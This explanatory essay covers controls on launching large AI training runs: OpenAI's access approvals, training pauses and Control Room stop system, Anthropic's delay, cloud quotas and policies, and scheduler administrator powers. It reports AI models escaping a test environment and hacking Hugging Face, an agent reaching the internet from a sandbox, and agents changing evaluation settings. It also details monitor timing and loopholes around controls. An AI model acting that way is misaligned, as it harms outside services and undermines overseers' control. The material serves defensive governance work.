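OpenAI has built several of the parts that an approval rule would need. In 2024 it required approval from more than one person to open the storage that held its most sensitive models. By November 2026 it had software that could cut off a research job within 35 seconds. But OpenAI built these controls to prevent theft and to stop models that misbehave, not to stop an employee from training a large model without permission.

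### What needed approval at OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that run Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Admission policies limited each job's privileges and network access, and jobs could contact only internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI therefore had the Kubernetes mechanism described earlier and could have added a rule about job size.

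OpenAI used a separate service, AccessManager, to handle staff requests for access. Each resource had a policy that set who could approve a request and how strict the process was. Access to stored model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles that would give staff the access they needed, and people checked the suggestions. OpenAI also required several people to approve changes to the code that configured its clusters.

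OpenAI's list of actions that needed several approvals did not include starting a training job. Fine-tuning a protected model would have needed them indirectly, because the researcher had to get access to the model's weights. This indirect requirement would not have covered a run that started from scratch, because it needed no existing weights.

AccessManager could have covered those runs too if OpenAI had treated permission to use more than, say, 256 GPUs as another sensitive resource. In the earlier example, Maria would request that permission, several people would approve it, and it would expire after 30 days. But the permission would be broader than a signed manifest because it would belong to Maria rather than to TR-208, so she could spend the month training something else.

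### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI described its response a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI immediately paused inference by its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning depends on it. OpenAI then restored a more restricted way to execute code and reviewed the paused workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

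OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and test the safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, were waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work moving first.

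Clearing workloads one by one resembles job approval, but the reviewers were deciding whether an environment could safely contain a model, not whether the company should train it. OpenAI did not say who cleared each workload, how many people had to agree, or who could release the large run. It also did not say whether software would have blocked anyone who restarted a job early. This may not have mattered in August, when the company's leaders wanted the pause, but it would matter if one of them wanted to end a pause quietly.

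#### How quickly people could stop a job

In August, stopping a misbehaving model at OpenAI still depended heavily on staff. Automated detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system paged the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Detection and review could therefore take about an hour. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covered.

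OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its top models from September 20, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge.

A secret training run would make very little progress in two and a half hours, although that is a long time for an agent that can attack other computers. Two and a half hours on 4,096 GPUs is 10,240 GPU-hours, or about 0.35% of TR-208. A control on unapproved training can therefore be much slower than one on misbehaving agents, as long as the person who ordered the run can't overrule it.

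#### Paperwork as a condition of training

On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Its long-term goal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky an activity is. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

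A gate could enforce such a requirement by refusing any job whose signed manifest lacks the digest of a safety case. The approvers would still have to judge whether the safety case's argument was sound.

### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that checks whether research jobs still have permission to use a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks "every research inference workload", including the generation of samples for training, evaluations and data processing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a stop works:

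1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in a job. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses the request.

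The job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the stop decision. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from a temporary cache of recent permission checks. A job on 4,096 GPUs would use about 40 GPU-hours in that time.

Control Room fails closed: if it breaks, is switched off or is tampered with, the inference engine rejects all requests that depend on Control Room until it recovers. OpenAI has accepted a bigger disruption than a launch-time approval check would cause, because a Control Room outage interrupts work in progress as well as new launches and restarts. This weakens the argument that an AI company could never tolerate a launch-time check on its research clusters.

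凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier-model research jobs and that the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate ways to shut down the models it serves to customers.

#### Reinforcement learning and pre-training

Refusing inference is an effective way to halt reinforcement learning, because the training program soon runs out of new answers from the model to train on.

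A permission check on inference would do little to stop a pre-training run. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text and the program compares each prediction with the real token, so the run doesn't normally use an inference engine to generate text. To stop it, a company needs a control over the job itself, such as canceling it in the scheduler. This matters for approvals because companies use pre-training to create large new models from scratch.

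#### Turning a stop control into an approval gate

A system that can withdraw a job's permission could also withhold it at the start. Every large job would begin stopped, and the gate would let it run only after verifying the approvers' signatures. For pre-training, the scheduler, rather than the inference engine, would do this check. The software change might be small, but the company would also have to choose the approvers and accept that they could refuse a run its leaders wanted.

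One engineer or monitoring model should be able to stop a job, because a mistaken stop usually causes only some idle time and perhaps a few hours of repeated work. But restarting a job stopped for safety reasons should require several people, including at least one who doesn't report to the team running it. Otherwise, the team could treat each stop as an interruption to clear as fast as possible.

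### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing its models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei presented it as a way to hold the company to a higher standard.

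A company can delay a run that hasn't started by not submitting the job. To enforce the delay in software, it could add a "not before" date to the signed manifest described earlier, which has only an expiry date. The gate would then refuse the job until that date, and moving the date earlier would require new signatures. Without such enforcement, whoever can order a delay may also be able to shorten it, and outsiders would have trouble telling that a run had begun early.

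Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) calls the wait experimental and says Anthropic also wants a legal restriction of up to 90 days.

This wait would be harder to enforce at the scheduler than a delayed launch. A model can help build its successor by writing training code, generating data or running experiments, mostly through inference. The scheduler could use the digests of starting weights discussed earlier to refuse training jobs that load the new model's weights during the 14 days. The systems that serve the model to staff would have to refuse inference requests for building the successor. They would also need to distinguish research that makes models more capable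 from safety testing, which the company would presumably want to continue. Project labels could help, but someone would have to check that staff used them honestly.

### Conditions for stopping in company policies

AI companies' safety policies also commit them to stop in some circumstances. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards are too weak for the risks. The companies also intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. These conditions have no effect until someone decides that the company has met them, so it matters a great deal who decides.

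The policies also differ in when they begin to apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to released models and some that OpenAI uses internally, so they don't cover models that haven't been trained yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts earlier. It calls for sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once customers have it. These measures deal mainly with what a model might do or what customers might do with it.

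Google DeepMind's safety framework, discussed earlier, also covers insiders but includes no check on launching training jobs.

#### Thresholds based on what a model can do

OpenAI has also proposed limits that all frontier developers would share, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how developers would pass it.

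One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower numbers are better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

A perplexity threshold would work less well than a FLOP threshold for a launch-time check, because the scheduler can calculate a job's maximum FLOP from its chips and time limit, but nobody can measure a model's perplexity before training it. The approvers could use a forecast from smaller runs and approve training only until the model reaches the threshold. An independent program would then measure perplexity at each checkpoint, on text the team had not seen, and the gate would require new signatures before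 the run went past the threshold.

### Misbehaving models and misbehaving staff

If TR-208 had valid approval and the model later attacked another company's servers during reinforcement learning, an approval gate would already have let the job through, but a monitoring system linked to Control Room could stop it quickly. If an executive instead ordered a large run without the required signatures and the model behaved normally throughout, the approval gate would block the job before it started. A monitor that looks for hacking, data theft and destructive behavior isn't designed to detect missing approvals.

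OpenAI's 2024 controls addressed human insiders, but they protected the weights and the clusters' configuration. Google's check on code before it runs on Borg also restricts insiders, mainly to protect user data. No AI company appears to have published an equivalent for training compute, under which even its leaders would need other people's approval to run a job above a set size, and software would block the job without that approval.

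Published accounts of schedulers at AI organizations tend to focus on sharing GPUs. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026 by the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, describes a scheduler that gives projects time budgets and fair shares. The scheduler is meant to put high-impact research first, shorten queues and keep the GPUs busy.

Some companies may have stricter controls than they describe. OpenAI withheld details of how it detects intruders on its research clusters, which is sensible because attackers could use them. Secrecy is less useful for a rule that restricts a chief executive, who can probably find out how it works anyway. Publishing the rule would help employees and board members notice if someone weakened it. A company could disclose its compute threshold, the number of signatures required and which approvers the chief executive can't dismiss, without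 revealing the software that checks them.

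## Cloud quotas and organization policies as an outside limit

An executive who can overrule everyone at an AI company may still need a cloud company to supply the chips, and the cloud company can refuse. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure already limit what customers can start, in two ways:

- The cloud company grants quotas and capacity reservations. These quotas apply to a customer's accounts, unlike the Kubernetes and Slurm quotas that divide up a single cluster.
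- The customer sets organization policies, which are rules over its own accounts. The cloud company's software enforces them, but the customer can usually change them without asking.

A company could write an approval rule as an organization policy, but its own staff would control that policy. Cloud providers control quotas, but they don't check whether a customer's approvers have agreed before granting a quota.

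### Quotas and reservations

AWS sets quotas separately for each account and Region (a geographic group of data centers) and rejects any launch that would exceed them. It measures GPU quotas in virtual CPUs. A server with eight H100s has 192 of these, so TR-208's 512 servers would need a quota of 98,304. The account's staff can request an increase, which AWS may approve, deny or grant in part.

The customer can then use the quota for any server in the same family, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. Servers with eight B200s also have 192 virtual CPUs, so Maria could switch to these faster chips without another request.

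Shared capacity reservations offer a way around a quota. AWS counts ordinary capacity reservations against the quota of the account that makes them. But that account can share a reservation with a second account, and AWS then adds the shared capacity to what the second account can run. A research account with no GPU quota could therefore use GPUs that another account had reserved.

Capacity Blocks, which are advance bookings of GPU servers, don't count against the ordinary quota. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* gives a separate limit of 256 servers on any date across all of a customer's accounts. A block can last up to 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. With H100s, that allows 2,048 GPUs, or 8,945,664 GPU-hours over 182 days, about three times TR-208's total. At 40% utilization, this is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the company's threshold. Each block holds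 at most 64 servers, so the run would need four blocks and would be practical only if the network between them were fast enough.

Google Cloud usually sets quotas for each project, such as a maximum number of H100s in one region. Requests for more must come from someone with permission to adjust quotas, and Google reviews them. The customer can also set a lower cap, but anyone with the same permission can remove it. An optional Google Cloud tool automatically requests increases of around 10–20% as usage nears the limit, unless the customer has set a cap. A company that wants quotas to restrain its staff should leave this tool off.

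Azure applies quotas to each subscription, its equivalent of an account, in each region. Anyone with the Contributor role can request a higher quota, and researchers may need that role for their ordinary work. Microsoft's *Submit an Azure Quota Group limit increase request* explains that customers can also pool their quota and move it between subscriptions themselves.

Quota reviews would do little to stop a secret run. Automated systems decide most requests at Google, using criteria such as available resources and how long the customer has used the service, according to the forum thread *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*. Microsoft usually answers requests within minutes. An executive at a large, established customer could probably get quota for an unapproved run as easily as for an approved one.

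### Policies that customers set for themselves

On AWS, a service control policy sets the maximum permissions for users in an account. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that a denial applies even to the account's administrators and its root user, the login with the most power.

Google Cloud customers can write rules about server type and the number of accelerators per server. Projects inherit these rules from the organization, but Google Cloud's *Custom constraints* shows how an administrator can override an inherited policy on a single project.

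Azure has a built-in policy that blocks any server size not on an approved list. According to Microsoft, a looser policy on one subscription can't override a denial set at a higher level, so someone has to change the higher-level policy or exclude the subscription from it. Kumar (2024) notes in *What Permission is required for configuring Azure policy* that staff who manage policies can also grant exemptions.

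These policies check what kind of server a user requests, but not how many the company is already running, so the company also needs quotas to limit the number.

| Limit | Who can raise or remove it | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS quota | AWS, when the customer asks | Capacity Blocks, and capacity shared by another account |
| Google Cloud quota | Google, when the customer asks; the customer can remove its own lower caps | Other projects and regions, which have their own quotas |
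| Azure quota | Microsoft, when the customer asks; the customer can move pooled quota | Other subscriptions and regions, which have their own quotas |
| AWS service control policy | The management account, or an account it chooses | The management account, and roles that AWS's own services use |
| Google Cloud organization policy | Staff with permission to set policies | Projects where an administrator has overridden the policy |
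| Azure Policy | Owners and Resource Policy Contributors | Excluded or exempted subscriptions and resources |

### A research account that can't start large GPU servers

Suppose the example company rents from AWS and has one account each for management, research and governance. Security staff who don't report to the research team run the governance account. AWS lets the management account hand control of policies to another account, and a security benchmark in Tenable's *2.1.5 Ensure delegated admin manages AWS Organizations policies* recommends using a dedicated account for this.

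The governance staff attach the following policy to the research account. It adapts a sample from AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)*:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "AllowOnlyListedServers",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotLike": {
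        "ec2:InstanceType": ["m7i.*", "p5.4xlarge"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The policy denies every type of server except the general-purpose `m7i` and the `p5.4xlarge`, which has one H100. A list of permitted types is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also blocks any new GPU server that AWS introduces. TR-208 would then proceed as follows:

1. Maria tries to start 512 `p5.48xlarge` servers, which have eight H100s each. AWS denies the request, even though she has full administrator rights in the research account.
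2. Three approvers sign the manifest for TR-208. The governance staff verify the signatures and add `p5.48xlarge` to the list.
3. Maria starts the servers. The account's quota of 98,304 virtual CPUs stops her from starting more than 512 of them.
4. The governance staff remove `p5.48xlarge` from the list. This blocks new launches but leaves the existing servers running, so someone has to shut them down after 30 days. If a server fails, Maria can't replace it until the governance staff add the type back.

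The policy needs a second statement to prevent Maria from starting a permitted server and then changing its type. Instruqt, which provides online training labs, includes one in its sample policy. Services such as SageMaker, which runs training jobs for customers, need their own rules. Some AWS services also act through roles that these policies can't restrict, so the company should test whether any of these services can start a large GPU server.

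AWS treats editing a policy and attaching it as separate permissions, which a company could give to two teams. This split would not ensure that two people approve each change, because anyone who can edit an attached policy can, acting alone, add `p5.48xlarge` to its list of allowed instance types. The governance account therefore needs its own rule requiring several people to review each change.

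The exempt management account is a bigger weakness. Its users could start GPU servers there or take policy control back from the governance account. They could also move the research account out of the policy's reach. CloudQuery, a cloud software company, lists moving accounts among the tasks reserved for the management account. Finally, they could turn off service control policies for the whole organization, which detaches all of them, and turning the feature back on doesn't reattach them.

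A GPU quota of zero in the management account would help, because AWS would have to agree before anyone could start ordinary GPU servers there. However, the account's users could still buy a Capacity Block.

To set a limit that executives can't remove, the company could ask AWS to accept certain changes only after an independent board member confirms them. AWS already manages some policies itself, including at least one that the customer can't change, in a service it has released to a small number of customers. These policies protect default settings rather than restrict GPU launches, but AWS could presumably manage a rule about GPUs in the same way.

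### Dedicated clusters and company-run sites

The example assumes Maria starts new servers for each run, but frontier labs often rent whole clusters for years and run their own schedulers on them. If the 512 servers are already on, TR-208 is a new job in the lab's Kubernetes or Slurm, and the cloud company receives no request it could refuse. OpenAI's 2024 research clusters on Azure worked this way. Microsoft's quotas could limit the size of a cluster, while OpenAI's own software controlled which jobs ran on it.

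Recent contracts are far larger than the limits on ordinary accounts. In October 2025, Amazon announced that Anthropic was using Project Rainier, a cluster with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips. The following month, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for capacity on AWS. At that scale, the contract determines how much compute the lab gets, and the lab signs it years before most of the training runs.

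The operator of a dedicated cluster knows how many chips it has supplied, and it can probably tell from power and network measurements when thousands of them start working together. But it can't tell from this whether the lab is training a new model or testing an old one, or whether anyone approved the job. To find unapproved runs, the operator would need a list of approved ones from the lab, with their sizes and dates. A lab that rents from several cloud companies could also move a run to another company if one of them questioned it.

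Some labs also have sites of their own. xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis for itself. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York, which the cloud company Fluidstack would build to Anthropic's requirements. A partner such as Fluidstack might still be able to cut the power or deny entry, but a lab that owns and operates its site has no outside provider it could ask to do this.

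### Duties to identify customers and report training

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. US providers would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that a provider would have to report even if it knew only that such training was highly probable.

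The rule is not in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not finalized, and President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025. Even if Commerce finalized the rule, it would not cover a US lab's secret run on a US cloud, because the lab is not a foreign customer.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used export controls instead. Under the rule, cloud companies were to treat helping to train certain advanced models for companies based in specified countries as a warning sign, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect as of May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026.

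The rule that replaced it that day does affect cloud companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, wants to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to give "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license.

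"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. TR-208's 4,096 would be more than five times the limit. Linked data centers count together, so a customer can't stay below the limit by spreading its chips among them.

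This rule gives operators a strong reason to find out who owns their customers and how much capacity each uses, but it doesn't require them to know which jobs the customers run. Some individual export licenses go further. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) cites "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for licenses to certain Middle Eastern countries. None of these measures would make a cloud company hold a US lab's training run until the lab's approvers had signed.

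### Objections to a provider veto

A lab may not want its cloud provider to know when it starts a major run. The check could reveal very little, since the provider would need only the run's reference number, its size and the approvers' signatures, not the code or data. Commerce defended its 2024 proposal by saying that many providers already collected the required customer information, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*. That argument is good for customers' identities but weaker for training plans, because a lab with a dedicated cluster doesn't normally have to announce each run.

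The provider may also have its own interest in the decision. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while developing competing models, and Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI in the lab's 2025 restructuring. A provider that competes with the lab might delay a run, and one that has invested in the lab might let a run through without the required signatures. To prevent delays, a contract could let the provider refuse only when signatures are missing or invalid, and require that software check them within minutes. To make it harder to skip the signatures, the lab could also keep its own gate, so that a secret run would need help from people at both companies.

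The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer, because a few cloud companies would gain a formal say over who can train large models, and governments could pressure them to use it. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the 2024 proposal included powers to bar foreign individuals or whole countries from US cloud services. However, a provider can already shut down servers it owns, and a veto that applies only when signatures are missing would not let it start its own run on a customer's cluster.

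The veto also offers no protection when the cloud company trains the model itself. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so its executives would control both the run and the outside check on it. Such a company would have to rely on the independent approvers discussed earlier.

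## Who can change the scheduler's rules

Even if the gate checks every signature and digest correctly, some employees can change it, because someone has to install it and fix it when it breaks. If one administrator can switch off the approval rule, that administrator can start a large run without the approvers' agreement.

The following table lists the people with this kind of power. In a small company, one engineer may hold most of these roles.

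| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster administrators | Change or delete ordinary admission policies and queue settings | Policies in files that they can't edit |
| Slurm operators and administrators | Create budgets, raise limits and appoint more operators | A worker program that holds the role instead of them and applies only approved changes |
| Database administrators | Edit stored limits, usage or approvals | Signed approvals, and a copy of the usage records that another team keeps |
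| Owners of the policy code | Approve a looser rule | Review by someone outside their team |
| Staff who run the control plane's machines | Replace the rule files or the scheduler | Temporary access that a second person grants, and regular tests by another team |
| Staff who run the identity system | Add someone to a privileged group | Approvals signed with hardware keys rather than logins, and alerts about group changes |
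| Cloud account owners | Start servers outside the cluster, or loosen cloud policies | A GPU quota of zero in exempt accounts, and a second person for policy changes |
| Emergency responders | Skip the check in a crisis | A second person's agreement, a short time limit and later review |
| Executives | Order any of the others to act | Approvers and auditors whom they can't dismiss |

Executives could undermine all the other controls. An executive may not know how to edit an admission policy but can order someone else to do it.

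AI agents can also end up with these powers. OpenAI says that in July 2026 its agents changed evaluation settings on its own research computers.

### Kubernetes administrators

Kubernetes grants permissions through roles. The `cluster-admin` role allows every action in the cluster, and Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends that administrators use it only when they specifically need it. The API server skips the permission check for members of the `system:masters` group, so taking away their roles does not limit their access. The guide advises against putting users in this group.

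Users in the `system:masters` group skip only the permission check, so admission rules still apply to them. However, they can delete those rules.

Ordinary admission policies can't prevent changes to admission policies. The API server doesn't apply them to such requests, because a faulty policy could then block its own repair. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design document for a solution, calls this the "self-protection gap" and considers malicious administrators as well as careless ones.

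Some narrower permissions are also powerful. `escalate` and `bind` let people grant rights they don't have, and `impersonate` lets one user act as another. Someone who can edit a namespace's labels may be able to change which policies apply there. Kueue's sample policy, for example, covers only labelled namespaces. The guide recommends reviewing permissions regularly, partly because a new account with a deleted user's name inherits any rights that nobody removed.

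#### Policies that API users can't delete

Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has been able to load admission policies from files on the API server's disk. The feature was alpha in that version and moved to beta in version 1.37, in August 2026. The API server loads the files before it accepts any requests, and users can't see, change or delete these policies through the API.

File-based policies can also protect ordinary ones. The API server rejects any attempt to delete a protected policy, even by an administrator with every permission in the cluster.

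The example company could put its 32-server policy in a file with few changes. It should also protect the Kueue settings that make large jobs wait for approval, which a second policy could do:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-approval-queues.static.k8s.io
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
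    - apiGroups: ["kueue.x-k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources: ["clusterqueues", "admissionchecks"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username in [
      'system:serviceaccount:policy:deployer',
      'system:serviceaccount:kueue-system:kueue-controller-manager']
    message: "Only reviewed changes may alter the approval queues."
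```

With a matching binding, this policy lets only two accounts change the queues and their checks. One belongs to the program that installs reviewed changes, and the other to Kueue, which has to update these objects as it runs. A complete version would also protect the rest of Kueue's configuration and software.

The policy identifies the two accounts by name, so the company also has to control who can act under those names. Kubernetes' guide suggests giving administrators weak accounts with impersonation rights, which makes accidental changes less likely. A company that follows this advice should make sure nobody can impersonate the two accounts named in the policy.

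According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, a file-based policy can't read a parameter object. It therefore can't use the list of approvals suggested earlier, and the Kueue controller would have to check approvals instead. Each API server also loads its own files, so if someone edits the file on one server, the new rule applies only to requests that reach that server. Each server publishes a hash of its current rules to help administrators spot such differences.

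An invalid file prevents an API server from starting. If someone introduces an error into the file while the server is running, the server keeps the last valid rules and logs the failure.

These files move control of the rule from cluster administrators to whoever can write to the API server's disk. On clusters that a company runs itself, these may be the same people. The Kubernetes documentation suggests distributing the files with configuration tools such as Ansible or Puppet, or with a ConfigMap, which is itself an API object. Anyone who controls that tool or can edit that ConfigMap can change the rule, so the company has to restrict access to them as carefully as access to the disk.

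On a managed Kubernetes service, the cloud provider runs the API servers, and customers usually can't install files on them. If the provider agreed to keep the approval policy on those servers, it could prevent anyone at the AI company from changing the policy.

### Slurm operators, administrators and coordinators

SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three special roles. A coordinator manages one account and can add users to it, change limits within it and cancel its jobs, but can't raise limits above those of the account's parent. An operator can change anything in the accounting database, create reservations and appoint other operators. An administrator can do all of this and also change anything in the running scheduler.

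Any operator could create the account and QOS that served as TR-208's permit. SchedMD describes no step that requires a second person's approval. If the company adds one, it should require approval from two different people, not just two operator accounts, because an operator can appoint other operators.

A coordinator poses less risk. If Maria coordinated the `tr208` account, she could let more colleagues use its GPU time. She presumably couldn't increase the total, because the budget is set on the QOS and SchedMD's description of the role covers only accounts, users and jobs.

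Slurm's budgets also depend on accurate usage records, which some routine repairs change. A fault can leave a job recorded as running after it has ended. An operator can correct the record, and Slurm then recalculates usage from before the earliest affected job, according to SchedMD. This can legitimately lower a project's total, so a lower total does not prove that the project used less.

Someone with direct access to the database could change the usage totals without using Slurm's commands. To detect this, another team could keep a daily copy of each approved run's usage. TR-208's QOS has the `NoDecay` flag, so its total should never fall, and any decrease needs an explanation.

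### A cluster whose website can't change it

Staff often approve change requests on an internal website. If that website can also make the changes, anyone who breaks into it can control the cluster.

DHinfra.at, an Austrian project that provides GPUs for humanities research, separates the two functions. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities*, describe how a privileged change reaches the cluster:

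1. A user requests the change on the public website, such as a new project, a new member or a larger storage quota.
2. The website saves the request in a queue. It holds no cluster credentials, so it can't make the change itself.
3. Someone approves the request, and the queue records who approved it and why.
4. A separate worker program regularly checks the queue for approved requests. It holds the credentials and makes the change.

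The main advantage is that an attacker who takes over the public website gets no credentials for the cluster. Every privileged change also leaves a record with a name and a reason. The developers can test the worker separately. They also built a test version of the platform with mock storage and a mock Slurm, so they can run the whole approval process before an update reaches the real cluster. An AI company would benefit from one because a mistake in its approval gate could leave thousands of GPUs idle.

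DHinfra.at is also evidence that this design doesn't need a large staff. Four or five developers built and run the platform, and their combined hours equal about one and a half full-time jobs.

The queue covers memberships, projects, remote logins and storage, but not individual jobs, which users submit to Slurm as usual. It could still handle TR-208's permit, which consisted of an account and a budget. The worker could create both after the approvers signed, and Slurm would then enforce the budget on each job.

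#### Adapting the worker for training approvals

DHinfra.at's worker was built for researchers whom its operators largely trust, so an AI company would need a stricter one. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues don't mention signatures on the queued requests. For TR-208, the company's worker should verify the three approvers' signatures itself rather than rely on the database.

The worker should also accept only a few kinds of request, such as creating the budget stated in a signed manifest, closing an expired account or cancelling a run. Slurm's operator role covers the whole database, so the worker's own code has to enforce this limit, and any change to that code needs careful review.

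DHinfra.at runs its platform services on the cluster's head node, the machine staff use to manage the others. An administrator with full control of that machine could probably reach the worker's credentials, so an AI company should put the worker on a separate machine that the cluster's administrators can't log in to.

Once the worker is reliable, people no longer need the operator role for everyday tasks. The company can remove the role from their accounts and grant it only for repairs.

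### How a company can change a rule safely

The company will need to change its rules, for example to raise the limit for unapproved jobs from 32 servers to 64. If the policy is a file in a code repository, an engineer can propose the change there, and everyone can see the old and new numbers side by side. Two other people have to approve the change, including one who doesn't work on the cluster. A deployment program then copies the approved version to the API servers, so no engineer needs permanent permission to edit the files there.

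The company could impose a two-day delay on changes that loosen the rules, which would give anyone who received an alert time to object. Stricter rules could take effect immediately, as could a return to the last reviewed version, which is usually what people need in an emergency.

The people who write the rules should be on a different team from those who run the scheduler. Scheduler engineers have to keep GPUs busy and queues short, so they will be under pressure to loosen a rule that holds up a large job. A separate policy team has less reason to give in, but it may miss a technical loophole, such as the forgotten QOS with a large `LimitFactor` described earlier. At least one reviewer therefore has to know the scheduler well.

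The repository's administrators can often merge a change without the required reviews. The company should turn off this ability where possible and send an alert when someone changes the review settings.

#### Temporary access

In 2023, Anthropic called for "two-party control" over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to the most critical systems. Someone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive access for a limited time. Anthropic called the design multi-party authorization and considered it practical even for new AI companies without large budgets.

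Anthropic was then putting these controls in place, and OpenAI has taken similar steps. In 2024, OpenAI's clusters required several people to approve configuration changes. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it was reducing permanent privileges in its research environment and collecting better security logs. Neither company has published who can change the rules for launching jobs.

Anthropic's proposal, which requires a coworker to approve each access request, would stop an outsider with one stolen password or an employee acting alone. It is weaker when the coworker is on the same team and approves such requests every day. For access to the scheduler's approval check, the approver should come from the policy team.

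Putting a time limit on an engineer's access doesn't undo the changes they make. If an engineer gets four hours of access and removes a rule in the first hour, the rule is still missing after the access ends. When the access expires, the deployment program should therefore restore the reviewed files, and someone should confirm that the approval gate works.

### Logs and alerts that administrators can't erase

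An administrator who controls a machine can usually alter its logs, so the scheduler should send each log entry immediately to a system that a different team runs. The scheduler's administrators should be able to add entries there but not edit or delete them. An outside assessor could hold a second copy of the log.

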